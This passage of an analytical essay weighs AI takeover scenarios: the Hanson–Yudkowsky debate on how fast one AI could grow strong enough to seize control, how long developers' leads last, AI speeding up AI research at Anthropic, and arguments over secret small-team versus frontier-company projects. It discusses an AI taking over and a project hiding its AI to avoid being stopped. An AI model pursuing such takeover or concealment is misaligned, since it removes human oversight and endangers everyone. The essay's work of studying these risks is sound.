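Hanson questioned the speed this would require. He thought an AI would have to double its ability about sixty times to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. To do that in a week, it would have to double every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky said he expected that getting an AI to the critical point would take some years, and that the argument would still hold if the explosion then took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for two years, though not easily.

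They also disagreed about how much AIs would learn from each other. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs with different designs would in effect store their knowledge in different languages, so even their ideas of an apple wouldn't match. He thought an AI could rewrite its own code far more easily than sell the improvement to an AI with a different design, so its gains would mostly stay with it. Hanson expected information to leak. He thought the leaders in farming and industry had pulled less far ahead than the first form of life did, mainly because others could copy them. He also listed shared standards and trade between competitors as reasons a leader might not get far ahead.

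Yudkowsky agreed that sharing could keep competitors level in some technologies. But he thought AI progress came with sudden, large jumps, so that even after everyone had shared everything, the next discovery might give one project the option of taking over. Hanson worried that such talk could be self-fulfilling, because if enough people expect the winner to take everything, they stop sharing and prepare for war, even if the technology gives the leader no such advantage.

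### The size of the lead in late 2026

The evidence so far mostly favours Hanson on the size of the lead. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of ability, which OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released seven weeks after it, scored 161.0. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Newer models have since replaced both at the top.

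Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. They are further behind at hacking, by six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and by four to seven according to a British government estimate reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These delays matter a lot for any plan to restrain later systems, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

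Hanson was also closer to the truth about copying. Companies mostly build their models from the same basic design, the transformer, and can train a new model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Yudkowsky was right that an AI good at research in one field would probably be good at many other things too. He expected AIs to be general minds, while in the scenario he attributed to Hanson, it took a large population of specialized AIs working together to do everything a person can.

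These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released, so the real leads may be longer. They also come from a period when people did most of the research. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that programmers might improve an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, though he thought this unlikely and said it would be some evidence against his view. He predicted a jump once an AI understood its own workings, which could still happen after slow progress.

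AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed external study of this at a single company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the increase to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

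Faster research makes a lead of the same length worth more. The lead itself may not get longer, because rivals can also use AI to speed up their research. Suppose the second company always reaches each stage three months after the first. If research at both companies runs ten times as fast, those three months contain two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and at a hundred times as fast they contain 25 years, so a three-month lead could be decisive.

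The leader would still need time for safety, so a short lead favors reckless projects over careful ones. If the leader spent two months of its three-month lead checking its AI before using it, it would have one month left to restrain everyone else. Faster research makes checking harder, because the AI would also be changing faster.

### Whether a small team should try

Even a project with a long enough lead might be wrong to use it. Dai has argued against MIRI's plan since 2004, and his 2025 essay gives five reasons the plan would have been a bad idea even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy.

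- The team was relying on its own new and controversial theory of ethics.
- A small team could easily miss dangers that were hard to see, and could never be confident enough to justify launching.
- If the plan had worked, a small group would at some point have held the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most people wouldn't have trusted the group with this if they had known, so it would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
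- The plan encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention.

Dai's second point leads to a dilemma. If the team was careful, it would never have pressed the launch button and the plan was pointless, but if it would have pressed the button, the plan was reckless. Dai doubts that a proof could have given the team enough confidence to launch, because even published security proofs in cryptography have failed, and MIRI would have been working on a harder problem, in secret and in a hurry. Another commenter replies that this argument would prove too much, since experts can build systems that are probably secure against certain kinds of attack. That's true, but experts trust those systems partly because other people have spent years trying to break them, and an AI that takes over the world on its first day can't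 have that kind of record.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the plan in a comment he called about 75 per cent his honest opinion and 25 per cent devil's advocacy. He thinks the first four faults are terrible, but that almost any project to build superintelligence would share them. An international project like CERN, the physics laboratory, would follow a better process, he argues, but it would still use untested ethics, miss hidden dangers, put a few people in a position to seize power and expose everyone to a risk most people don't want. If it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would finish first.

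Byrnes also separates the plan to build Friendly AI from Yudkowsky's efforts to publicise the subject. Dai's evidence for the fifth objection is that Shane Legg first came across the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced Legg to the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky could have done both without planning to build anything. Byrnes doubts that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, and guesses they expected MIRI to fail. This seems a good answer to the fifth objection as Dai states it, though the publicity may well have sped up the race.

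Whether Byrnes is right about the other four depends mostly on whether people can stop everyone from building superintelligence. Dai would rather slow AI down and use the time to produce more exceptionally intelligent people, for example by selecting embryos. Byrnes replies that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so more of them might bring the same outcome sooner. He also argues that superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power, which would make secret projects very hard to stop. But a halt looks more feasible than Byrnes assumes while the leading models still need huge data centres.

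The faults also vary in severity. An international project could let thousands of outside experts look for dangers that a secret team of a dozen would miss. Byrnes shows that MIRI's plan wasn't uniquely bad, but doesn't show that its faults didn't matter.

How much risk one more team adds depends on how many others are building general AI. Suppose every team has a dangerous design and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe and launching it. If nobody else is building, one team raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 10 per cent. If ten teams are already building, and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 65 per cent, and an eleventh team raises it to 69. Dai's case was therefore strongest in 2004, when hardly anyone was trying to build general AI, while Byrnes's reply applies much better when many teams are trying.

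### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic makes the best-known version of this argument today. It has long held that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, so it's better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also argues that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, and Amodei adds that a leading company can raise standards across the industry.

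Anthropic's approach requires much less of the leading developer than Yudkowsky's did. Anthropic doesn't claim to have a proof that its AI is safe, and its AI wouldn't have to stop anyone else's. Other companies would have to copy its methods voluntarily, or governments would have to require them by law.

In the example with eleven teams, the newcomer's effect on the other ten matters most. If its good example cuts each rival's chance of a fatal mistake from 10 to 9 per cent, the overall chance of disaster falls back to 65 per cent, about what it would have been without the newcomer. If competition makes the rivals hurry instead, and their chance rises to 11 per cent, the overall chance rises to 72 per cent. A careful company can therefore do good or harm mainly through its influence on its rivals, which is hard to measure. METR's visit is some evidence of a good example, since Anthropic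 let outsiders spend 11 weeks investigating how fast its research was accelerating. If rivals do the same, everyone will get better warning of an intelligence explosion. But competition gets in the way, since Anthropic said its redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers.

Many people think Anthropic's influence has been bad. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). It had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott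 and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signers agree about Anthropic but not about much else. Tegmark and Soares, who both signed, want superintelligence stopped until it is safe. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of many informed people, which was Dai's fourth objection, but it doesn't offer a shared alternative.

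Its main charge is hard to dismiss, though, because the argument for staying at the frontier fails if the company won't slow down when it needs to. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Cotra judges from METR's findings that it already has. Anthropic sold shares to the public the day after the statement appeared, raising more than $81 billion, and its new shareholders will presumably want it to keep growing.

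A company that slowed down alone would also soon lose its place at the frontier. If open-weight models kept improving at their recent pace, then after a four-month pause anyone could download a model about as good as the company's best public one. The company would still know a lot about safety, and it might keep stronger models for its own use, but it would have less influence over companies that had carried on.
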